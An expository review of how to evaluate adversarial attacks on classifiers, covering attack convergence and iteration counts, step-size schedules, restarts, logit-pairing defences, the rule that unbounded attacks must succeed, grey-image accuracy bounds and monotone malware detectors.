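In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network that detects phishing links. They tested budgets up to 0.30, in units of each feature's standard deviation, but their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10 even when the budget was larger. Their one-step attack always moved every feature by the full budget. Averaged over the budgets, accuracy was 72.5% under PGD and 61.0% under the supposedly weaker one-step attack. On a second dataset, of network intrusions, the figures were 73.3% and 69.2%. They varied the step size and confirmed that it had caused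 the odd result.

### Checking that an attack has converged

An attack needs at least enough iterations to reach the edge of the region, and it may need more to find a part of the region where it succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the iteration count for at least a few inputs. The curve should rise and then level off, and if it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. A quicker test is to double the count and see whether the success rate goes up.

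For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they report that white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations with a step size of one level. The edge is only eight such steps from the centre, so most of these iterations go into searching the region rather than crossing it. Black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries. The required count tends to be proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size, as how far the steps must reach suggests, but it also depends on the dataset and the distance measure.

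Carlini and colleagues also cite a case where even a million iterations proved necessary. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, attacked several MNIST classifiers and counted an attack as successful if its $\ell_2$ distance was at most 3. One was an ordinary network, and one was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A third was Qian and Wegman's own "nonexpansive" design, which ensures that no output score changes by more than the $\ell_2$ size of the change to the input. Accuracy under attack was:

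| Maximum iterations | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Nonexpansive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% |

At 100 iterations the adversarially trained network looks best by a wide margin, and at 10,000 it has fallen behind the nonexpansive one. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so a longer run finds closer errors. On one image of a 0, it took a perturbation of size 4.4 to get the label "5" after 1,000 iterations, and one of 2.1 after 10,000. Only the second is within the limit of 3. (The network had trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so its low final accuracy doesn't tell us how well it resists those.)

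Qian and Wegman attribute the flat part of the nonexpansive column to the design's guarantee that the label can't change unless the perturbation is at least half the gap between the two highest scores. For the guarantee to cover every perturbation of size 3, an image would need a gap of 6, and the average gap was 2.8. So the guarantee probably doesn't cover all of the images that survived, and other attacks might still succeed on some of them.

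The adversarially trained column also shows a weakness of the doubling test. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points between 100,000 and a million iterations, a little over three doublings. If each doubling had the same effect, it lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points, or seven images in a thousand. An evaluator who tried one doubling on a few hundred images could easily miss that. Increasing the count tenfold is a more sensitive test, although it takes more computation.

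### Logit pairing

The best-known defence to fail against attacks with more iterations is adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The method attacks images during training and adds a penalty when the logits for an image and its attacked version differ. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

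In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network released with the code for adversarial logit pairing. The code's PGD attack took 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 lowered the network's accuracy significantly, and an attack of up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. This targeted attack produced the chosen label on 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

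To see why 20 steps had been too few, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a surface around test images, moving each image by varying amounts along the sign of the gradient and along a random pattern of pluses and minuses. Around some images, the logit-paired network's surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and lower close to the original image. An attack that follows the gradient uphill makes slow progress on such a surface. For nearly all the images, the attack needed more steps on the logit-paired network than on the ordinary one, but at 16/255 it eventually reduced both networks' accuracy to roughly zero.

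Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network. They said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so Engstrom and colleagues didn't strictly refute the 27.9%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more versions. These included two cheaper methods from the same proposal that don't require attacks during training: clean logit pairing, which compares the logits of different unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 76.5 levels (0.3), they measured these accuracies:

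| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 levels, one run | 200 steps of 50 levels, one run | 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the default settings. With steps of 2.55 levels, the attack needs 30 of its 40 iterations to get from the original image to the edge of the perturbation budget, leaving only ten to search there. With steps of 50 levels, it reaches the edge in two iterations and can jump over small bumps in the loss. The column with 50-level steps changes both the step size and the iteration count, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

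The last column shows how much restarts can add even after 200 iterations. Carlini and Wagner had already explained the reason: gradient descent is a greedy search, which can get stuck at a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. More iterations from there don't help, but a run from a different starting point might. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $R$ independent runs succeeds with probability

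$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

If a single run succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.001, the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 1% with ten runs and 99.995% with 10,000. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of each run for individual images and found that some images reached a high loss only from a good starting point. Carlini and colleagues say that using at least ten random starts has been effective in earlier research, but ten would have been far too few for images like these. The full attack used up to two million gradients per image, compared with 40 under the default settings.

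Adversarial logit pairing did much better on MNIST than the two versions that need less computation. It also slightly outperformed adversarial training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best adversarially trained network. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't say whether this advantage was real or whether the bumpier surface was still preventing the attacks from finding errors. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% against a ten-step attack to 3.6% against stronger attacks. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell less, from 25.5% to 16.3%.

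### Converged attacks that still miss errors

The inventors of another defence, which combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong classes, overestimated its robustness because they ran their attacks for only ten iterations. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) suspected that the attacks hadn't converged, for two reasons. At a budget of 0.02, the defence appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained network, 30.4% to 27.8%, even though it wasn't trained directly to resist attacks. PGD was also less effective than a nearly identical attack that starts at the original image instead of a random point.

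The original attacks took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. An attack starting at the original image could therefore reach the edge only on its last step, and only if the gradient's sign never changed. From a random start, some pixels could never reach the far edge at all. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
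| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, three runs per image | 7% |
| Adding a different attack | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the survivors | 0% |

Raising the count beyond 250 made no difference, so by the doubling test PGD had converged at 10%. Yet every surviving image had an adversarial example within the budget. The attack that found the last of these examples starts from an image the model already misclassifies, well outside the budget, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original. Convergence therefore shows that running PGD for more iterations won't help, but it doesn't rule out that a different attack might succeed.

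### Changing the step size or the budget during the search

An evaluator using a fixed step size has to choose between large steps that cover the region quickly and small ones that can settle on a narrow peak. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, to start with large steps and shrink them when progress slows, so the user chooses only the iteration count.

The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one edge of the allowed region to the other. The attack then reconsiders the step size at set checkpoints, which in a 100-iteration run come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size wasn't halved at that checkpoint. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. Each update also keeps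 part of the previous one, which smooths the path.

In the earlier example, an attack with five-level steps kept jumping over a band of errors 3 to 4 levels from the original. Halving the step twice would reduce it to 1.25 levels, and three such steps from the original would land at 3.75, inside the band.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without smoothing) on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but it left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, only slightly lower than the 54.84% left by the best single version of PGD. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based directly on the difference between class scores lowered the PGD figure to 50.42%, so the choice of loss mattered more here than how the attack chose its steps.

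They also found that the loss under ordinary PGD tends to level off after a few iterations. Very small steps are the exception, but they don't give better results. They conclude that the iteration count alone is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. With Auto-PGD, the count also changes the path the attack takes. A run of 1,000 iterations explores for longer than a run of 25, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping the long run after 25 iterations is therefore not the same as running a 25-iteration attack.

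Chao Pan and colleagues also vary the budget during the search in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, mentioned earlier. Their attack aims at the most likely wrong labels one at a time, using up to 150 iterations for each, in blocks of 30. The step size is half the budget in the first block and halves with each new one. With a budget of 8 levels, the first block goes as follows:

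1. For ten iterations, the search may go up to 12 levels from the original (the budget plus the step size).
2. For the next ten, the limit is 8 again.
3. For one iteration, the limit drops to 4 (the budget minus the step size), which pulls the image back towards the original and acts as a partial restart.
4. For the last nine, the limit is 8.

After every iteration, the attack clips a copy of the image to the real budget of 8 levels and stops if the model misclassifies that copy.

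The attack succeeded only slightly more often than AutoAttack, lowering the RobustBench leader's accuracy to 73.59%, compared with 73.71% under AutoAttack. But it averaged 108 forward passes per image, while AutoAttack used 5,810. When Pan and colleagues removed only the widening, accuracy on the top three CIFAR-10 models rose by just 0.12 to 0.27 points. Much of the reduction in forward passes probably comes from stopping early, aiming at likely labels and rerunning the attack only on images the model had nearly misclassified.

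Still, the attack found some errors that rerunning AutoAttack would have missed. On one model, it broke 18 images that AutoAttack had failed on. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on 10 of them every time.

### What the path of an attack shows

Most evaluators record only where an attack ends. In August 2026, Durgule recorded every step of 20-step PGD runs on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, Durgule followed 3,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack, with one random start per image and an attack budget of 0.1.

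Steps-to-failure is the first iteration at which the label is wrong. On the ordinary network, most failures came at the first update. On the network trained at 0.1, failures were spread over the run, and on the one trained at 0.2, many images survived to the end. The share of images that have failed by step $t$ is the success rate of a $t$-step attack that keeps any error it finds, so one recorded run gives the whole convergence curve up to its last step. This works for PGD with a fixed step size, but not for Auto-PGD, whose path depends on the planned number of steps. An image that survives a 20-step run has no known failure step, and might fail at the 21st.

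The average loss was much less informative. For the two adversarially trained networks, it followed similar paths and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth or slowly rising loss doesn't measure robustness. The agreement between successive gradients didn't measure it either. At the first step, agreement was much higher for the network trained at 0.1 (0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1) than for the more robust one (0.20).

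The comparison of losses is weaker than it looks, because the paths come from attacks at a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar losses. A fairer test would compare the paths at 0.2, where the networks clearly differ. The general point is still plausible, since an average loss can hide a few images with very high losses among many with low ones, but testing one small network design on one easy dataset isn't enough to establish it.

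### When more iterations don't help

A longer attack can score worse than a shorter one if only its last image counts. Suppose an attack alternates between a misclassified image and a correctly classified one. It succeeds if it stops after 21 steps and fails if it stops after 20 or 22. Keeping any misclassified image found along the way, as AttackBench does, fixes this. Tramèr and colleagues used this rule against a defence with a reported accuracy of 57%. Their improved attack had already reduced the accuracy to below 20%. Adding the rule, restarts and attacks on each wrong label in turn reduced it to below 5%.

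A fixed step that is too large also wastes iterations. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compares step sizes for a ten-iteration attack with a budget of 8/255. Steps of 0.01, or about 2.6 levels, cut the detectors' performance score by 64.8%. Steps of 0.03 cut it by 57.6%, and steps of 0.05, which are larger than the budget, cut it by 40.1%. Once steps reach twice the budget, each iteration moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its allowed range, skipping the values in between. With a budget of 16/255, the best step size was 0.03, so a step size that works well for one budget can work poorly for another.

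The attacks in *RAID* are also transfer attacks, computed on substitute detectors and tested on others. The iterations raise the loss on the substitutes, and the attacker hopes that the target will make the same mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend continuing until the substitute gives the wrong label with high confidence, because such images are more likely to transfer. Iterations beyond that point may only exploit quirks that the target doesn't share, and success on the target can level off or even fall while the loss on the substitute keeps rising. The doubling test therefore has to use the success rate on the target.

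Extra iterations don't help an attack that gets no information from the model. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked a tree-based classifier, whose output stays constant over small regions and then jumps. Their method estimated gradients by changing each input slightly, but most of these changes had no effect on the output. The classifier's average accuracy stayed at 92.0% whether the attack took 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps. The attack therefore passed the doubling test, but a random search that needs no gradients lowered average accuracy to about 36%.

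On some models, a gradient attack reaches nearly full strength within a few steps, and the perturbation budget, ε, matters far more. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of conventional neural networks that classify rows of a table depended heavily on ε and very little on the number of gradient iterations. Large pretrained models for the same tasks were more sensitive to the iteration count. For a second attack, which searches without gradients, the iteration count mattered mainly on a dataset of web addresses and on tree-based models.

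## The view that an unbounded attack must always succeed

Many evaluators hold that an attack with no limit on the perturbation must succeed on every image, so a failure means that something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues write that "with unbounded distortion, any classifier should have 0% robustness to attack", and they advise evaluators to improve any attack that stays below 100% success at a large enough budget. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to run an unbounded attack and to extend the curve of accuracy against budget until it reaches zero. They say any attack should eventually reach zero accuracy, if only by replacing the image with one that really belongs to another class. If an attack never does, they conclude that the evaluator is applying it incorrectly.

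Athalye and colleagues had good reason to suspect that an attack was weak before concluding that a model was robust. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that had all appeared to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the budgets that the defences' inventors had chosen.

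### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The attacker may submit any valid input.
2. The model gives at least one valid input a label other than the original image's label.
3. The original label stays the standard of correctness, whatever the new input shows.
4. The search finds an input that the model labels differently.

It follows that the attack succeeds on every image.

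An attacker's task is much easier when any valid input is allowed. At a budget of 8/255, the attacker has to find an error very close to one particular photograph of a cat. With no limit, the attacker succeeds with any image that the model doesn't label "cat".

Unless a model gives every valid image the same label, there is at least one valid image that it labels differently from the original. An ordinary accuracy test is enough to rule out that exception. For example, if the original is labeled "cat", a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% clean accuracy must give a different label to at least 8,000 of the 10,000 test images.

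An unbounded attack can count as a success only because the evaluator keeps the original label. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, a model that answers "ship" is right about the new picture but is marked wrong because the label is still "cat". Reaching 100% success therefore doesn't show that the model is bad. It is a check on the attack, which should succeed when nothing limits it.

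These three premises imply that the model's true robust accuracy is zero, which is what Athalye and colleagues say about classifiers. Carlini and colleagues claim that the attack will succeed, which also requires the search to find the input. When an unbounded attack fails, at least one premise must be false, and the rule is to conclude that the search failed. That conclusion is right if the other premises hold, but they may not hold for some models, such as those that can decline to answer.

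A search can fail even with an unlimited perturbation budget. The 20-step attack described earlier is one example, because it could move a pixel by only 40/255 from its starting value. Athalye and colleagues don't accept a shortage of steps as an excuse, because they think it is not meaningful to restrict an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations. An evaluator can also attack without gradients by submitting test images from other classes until the model returns a different label. This should usually work on the first try if the classifier is accurate.

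*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) applied the rule to a defence that passes each image through a secret transformation before classifying it. The AI-Guardian paper had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 2.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no two valid images are more than 1 apart, and an attacker with that budget could replace any image with any other. Carlini calls the result "completely impossible". A weak attack can succeed less than 30% of the time at any budget, but the model can't really be that robust. Keeping the transformation secret doesn't help, because an attacker can swap images without knowing the transformation.

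AI-Guardian's inventors also reported a success rate below 15% when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. Carlini considers this exceptionally unlikely, but not mathematically impossible. The attacker has to keep the outer tenth of the original, so they can't submit every valid input. A model that had learned to classify pictures by their borders would still label a cat picture "cat" if a ship filled the middle. AI-Guardian was not such a model, and Carlini reduced its accuracy on MNIST to zero with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 after recovering its secret transformation.

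### The grey-image argument

Carlini and colleagues make another argument, which works at half the full budget and doesn't depend on the search. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so it is at most 0.5 away from 0.5. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every test image into the same solid grey picture.

The model has to give that picture some label. If it answers "frog", it is right about the images that started as frogs and wrong about all the others. Let $p_k$ be the share of test images in class $k$. Then for any model

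$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = 0.5 \;\leq\; \max_k p_k$$

With ten classes of equal size, the limit is 10%. A model that answers at random can't beat it either, because its average accuracy on the grey picture is a weighted average of the class shares. (An 8-bit image has no level exactly halfway between 0 and 255, so a strict version of the argument needs a budget of 128/255, or about 0.502.)

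The attacker needs no gradients, iterations or access to the model, because the grey picture is the same for every model. An evaluator can therefore recognise an impossible result just by reading it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper on SABRE, a defence that processes each image before classifying it, and asked for one sign that the evaluation might be flawed. GPT-4 picked out an accuracy of about 92.66% at a budget of 0.5 and cited the grey picture. Carlini confirmed the objection and traced SABRE's apparent robustness to one line of the evaluation code. Fixing that line lowered SABRE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of only 8/255.

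The same reasoning limits robust accuracy at smaller budgets, because two images can become identical without turning grey. If a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 are a distance $d$ apart, a budget of $d/2$ lets the attacker turn both into the picture halfway between them. Any label the model gives that picture is wrong for at least one of the two. Suppose a test set has 100 threes and 100 sevens, and we can form 40 separate pairs of a 3 and a 7 that are at most twice the budget apart. Then every classifier gets at least 40 of the 200 images wrong under attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed 80%.

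Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this idea into a general method for two classes. Optimal transport finds the way of moving one distribution onto another that minimizes a chosen cost. With a suitable definition of cost, the minimum cost of matching the two classes determines the lowest error rate that any classifier can have at a given budget. Bhagoji compared this error rate with the performance of robustly trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) derives similar lower bounds for more than two classes.

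Carlini and colleagues also give a limit for $\ell_2$ attacks on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a defence can't credibly claim that attackers typically need a larger change than that. For at least half of the digits, the attacker could replace the digit with that similar image. This would fail only if the model gave the replacement the original digit's label, which would be an error even without an attack.

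### Random guessing or zero

The 2019 checklist gives two different end points for the curve. Under one item, accuracy at high distortion should fall to the level of random guessing, which is 10% with ten balanced classes. Under another, it should reach 0%.

A change that destroys the picture without taking the model into account should reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. If the attacker turns every image grey, a model that answers "frog" every time is still right on the 10% of images that were frogs. Heavy random noise has a similar effect, but the amount needed depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit through noise of up to 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

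An attacker who can choose a different picture for each image should be able to reduce accuracy to zero. The attacker can replace every image except the frogs with grey, and replace each frog with a picture that the model labels "ship". With a budget of 1, this works on any model that returns more than one label. With a budget of 0.5, it may fail because some valid images are out of reach, and a model could in principle label everything within 0.5 of a frog "frog". At that budget, the grey picture therefore guarantees only that accuracy falls to 10% or less.

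In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) conflates random-guessing accuracy with 0% accuracy, expecting 0% because an attacker can set every pixel to 0.5. That argument only justifies expecting 10%. If an unbounded attack stops at 10%, a model with 90% clean accuracy passes the random-guessing test, but the attack has succeeded on only 88.9% of the images the model originally classified correctly. A better attack should succeed more often, unless the model gives every image the same label or answers at random. Attacks can also reduce accuracy below 10% well before the budget reaches 0.5, as Zhou and colleagues' PGD attack did at 64/255.

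### Measuring distance instead of success

If an unbounded attack succeeds on every model, its success rate can't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how large a change the attack needed, as a full curve or as the mean or median distance. Evaluators who want a success rate can state a threshold and count an attack as failed if it needs a larger change.

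This works best with minimum-norm attacks. PGD with a budget of 1 is also unbounded, but its update rule does not favour images close to the original, so we can learn little about the model from how far PGD moves the image.

Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, followed this advice. Their defence trains a network to respond similarly to an image and to a version with fewer brightness levels. They ran Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack on six CIFAR-10 networks, and it fooled all six on every image. The mean $\ell_2$ distance was 0.108 for an ordinary network, 0.697 for one trained against PGD and 0.804 for one trained with their defence.

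Their network looks best by this measure, but it did worse when they fixed the budget. Under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255, it had 34.4% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the network trained against PGD. The two tests use different norms, which may explain some of the reversal. A few very resistant images can also raise the mean distance. If a model's nearest errors are 0.1 away on four images and 5 away on a fifth, the mean distance is 1.08 and the median is 0.1. The distances are also upper bounds, so a network looks more robust when the search works less well on it.

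Addepalli and colleagues also tried DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack. After DeepFool, the six networks misclassified between 89.51% and 95.12% of the images. On the ordinary network the figure was 94.66%, although Carlini and Wagner's attack had found an error for every image. DeepFool's search therefore missed errors that existed, which is consistent with the rule. These failures also make DeepFool's mean distances hard to interpret, because the average must either leave out the images on which the attack failed, which are probably the hardest, or include changes that caused no error. For this reason, Addepalli and colleagues compared their DeepFool distance only with those of networks on which the attack had a similar success rate.

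### The rule as a routine check

Researchers now often use the rule to argue that their defence doesn't rely on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues listed an unbounded attack's failure as one of five warning signs of masking. The others are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, that random sampling finds errors which gradient attacks miss, and that a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Zhou and colleagues checked their defence for all five signs, reported 0% accuracy under the unbounded attack, and concluded that the defence doesn't use gradient masking.

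Addepalli and colleagues likewise listed 100% success for unbounded attacks among their checks, even though DeepFool had fallen short. Carlini and colleagues say that any attack should reach 100%, so a literal reading of their rule would require explaining DeepFool's shortfall. Accepting one successful attack still seems reasonable, because one is enough to prove that the errors exist.

In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) found that seven-step PGD reduced their networks' accuracy to zero at large budgets, and took this as a sign that gradient masking was absent. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) draws the same conclusion from the same test. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) more cautiously treats a failed check as a possible indicator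 of masking.

Using the check this way reverses the original inference. Athalye and colleagues argued that if an unbounded attack fails, the evaluator should improve it. It doesn't follow that an attack that succeeds without a bound is reliable at a small budget.

Gomes's results show how far apart the two can be. Gomes ran PGD without a budget on 25 CIFAR-10 models and compared PGD with AutoAttack at 8/255. Four of the models had these accuracies:

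| Model | Unbounded PGD | PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter | 0% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 4.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |

Feature Scatter, a published defence, passes the unbounded check perfectly, but PGD overstates its robust accuracy by at least 28.5 percentage points at the budget that matters. Adversarial Interpolation has a similar gap and is the only one of the 25 models to fail the check. The evidence for that failure is weak, because all of Gomes's accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test on about 200 images, and the 4% that survived would be only eight of them.

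Gomes suspected six of the models of masking their gradients, so the check missed five. Three of those five had mainly disrupted one-step attacks, and PGD did nearly as well as AutoAttack on them even at 8/255, so we shouldn't expect an unbounded PGD attack to expose them. But the check also missed the other two, gradient clipping and Feature Scatter, which did disrupt PGD.

An unbounded attack can succeed easily because a budget of 1, about 32 times as large as 8/255, lets the attacker make the picture unrecognisable. Success shows that the attack code runs and that its steps eventually lead to a different label, but not whether the attack can find a misclassified image within a few brightness levels of the original.

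Tests at the budget in question are much stronger evidence for a defence than a fall to zero accuracy at large budgets. Addepalli, Jain and Babu ran several on their defended CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy only from 55.21% to 55.20%, and 1,000 restarts of a 50-step attack lowered it from 55.30% to 54.55%. AutoAttack lowered it further, to 51.48%.

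Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on their checklist in this way. They describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and they use the first item to tell evaluators not to follow the list mindlessly. They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every recommendation, and they note that some of the strongest, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't. Athalye and colleagues similarly say that their five signs may miss some cases of masked gradients.

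These warnings are hard to reconcile with the wording of the rule, which is that an unbounded attack's success rate should always be 100%. But Carlini and colleagues included each item on their list because they knew of several broken evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw, and they allow evaluators to depart from the list with justification. On that reading, an evaluator whose unbounded attack fails should first suspect the attack, and should credit the model only after showing which of the other premises is false.

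## The view that some models can withstand unlimited perturbation

Some models provably resist attacks with no limit on the size of the change. The simplest is a classifier that gives every image the same label, but it is useless in practice. More practical examples come from malware detection, where attackers can add as much as they like to a program but can't easily remove the parts that do the damage. Models that may decline to answer can also qualify, depending on how the evaluator scores a refusal.

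### Models that always give the same answer

An unbounded attack can succeed only if the model gives some valid image a different label, and even a linear model with nonzero weights may never do so. Take the two-class linear classifier from earlier, which answers by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, and let every pixel lie between 0 and 1. The weighted sum can't fall below minus the total size of the weights, so

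$$w \cdot x + b \;\geq\; b - \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the bias $b$ exceeds $\sum_i |w_i|$, the score is positive for every valid image. With 3,072 weights of size 0.001, the sizes sum to 3.072, so a bias of 4 keeps the score at 0.928 or more. (The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Pixels can't go below 0, so only the negative weights can lower the score.)

With ten classes, each class $k$ has its own weights and bias, and the highest score wins. The model always answers "cat" if, for every other class $k$,

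$$b_{\text{cat}} - b_k > \sum_i |w_{\text{cat},i} - w_{k,i}|$$

On a test set with ten classes of equal size, this model correctly classifies only the 10% of images that show cats, even before an attack. No attack changes any of its answers, so its accuracy stays at 10% at every budget. The attack success rate is 0% among the images it initially classified correctly. The grey-image argument shows that no model can exceed 10% accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

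The attack fails because the model labels every image "cat", not because of gradient masking. The gradient can be nonzero and point in the right direction, and PGD can follow it to the image with the lowest "cat" score, but the model still labels that image "cat". An evaluator who blamed the attack would be looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Running the model on the test set would reveal the cause, because every prediction would be "cat".

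A targeted attack can fail on a much more useful model. A ten-class classifier that never returns "ship" can still have 90% clean accuracy, and an untargeted attack may succeed on every image, but no attack can produce the label "ship". This can happen even if no single class always scores higher than "ship". For example, suppose the input is one number $x$ between 0 and 1, and three classes have scores of $x$, $1 - x$ and 0.4. The third class scores higher than the first when $x$ is below 0.4 and higher than the second when $x$ is above 0.6. But the higher of the first two scores is always at least 0.5, so the model never returns the third class. An evaluator should therefore check that the model returns the target label on at least one input before treating a failed targeted attack as a fault.

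### Malware detectors and one-way changes

The rule also assumes that the attacker may swap the input for any other valid one. But a malware author gains nothing by replacing a malicious program with a harmless calculator, which would get past the detector but leave no malware to run. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that the size of the change doesn't matter, though, because victims don't look at the binary code.

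Many malware detectors read a list of a program's features, such as the library functions it imports, without running the program. Suppose a detector flags any program with a score of at least 1. A suspicious import adds 2 to the score, and an import typical of harmless software subtracts 0.4. If a malicious program scores 2, an attacker can add three harmless imports that the program never uses, lowering its score to 0.8 and evading the detector.

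Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, prevent this by building a detector whose score never falls when a feature rises. Write $x \leq x'$ if no feature has a lower value in $x'$ than in $x$. The classifier $f$ is monotone if

$$x \leq x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \leq f(x')$$

Suppose a malicious program $x$ scores at or above the detection threshold $t$. An attacker who can only add features produces some $x'$ with $x \leq x'$, so $f(x') \geq f(x) \geq t$, and the detector still flags the program. The proof holds for any number of additions and any amount of computation, even if the attacker knows every parameter of the detector. In the example, a monotone detector can't give the harmless import a negative weight, so the score stays at 2 or above. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations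 with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) gets the same guarantee from a neural network by forbidding negative weights, then relaxes the restriction to regain some accuracy.

The hard part is finding features that attackers can't lower. Incer and colleagues went through the features of an earlier detector and asked which way an attacker could cheaply change each one. They dropped features that were easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and redesigned others:

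- Anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but a malware author can't easily get one from Microsoft. The feature is therefore 1 when the trusted signature is missing, so that the easy change raises it.
- An attacker can load the same library either at the start or while the program runs. Separate features for the two would let one fall as the other rose, so Incer and colleagues merged them.
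- Packers are tools that hide a program's contents. Switching from one packer to another is easy, so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.

Incer and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on a collection of 1.1 million programs and tested them on later scans. Averaged over five test periods, an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware, with false alarms on 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone detector caught 61.9%, with false alarms on 1.0%. They call the gap of about 13 points the cost of security. The monotone detector had only about half as many features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the monotone constraint.

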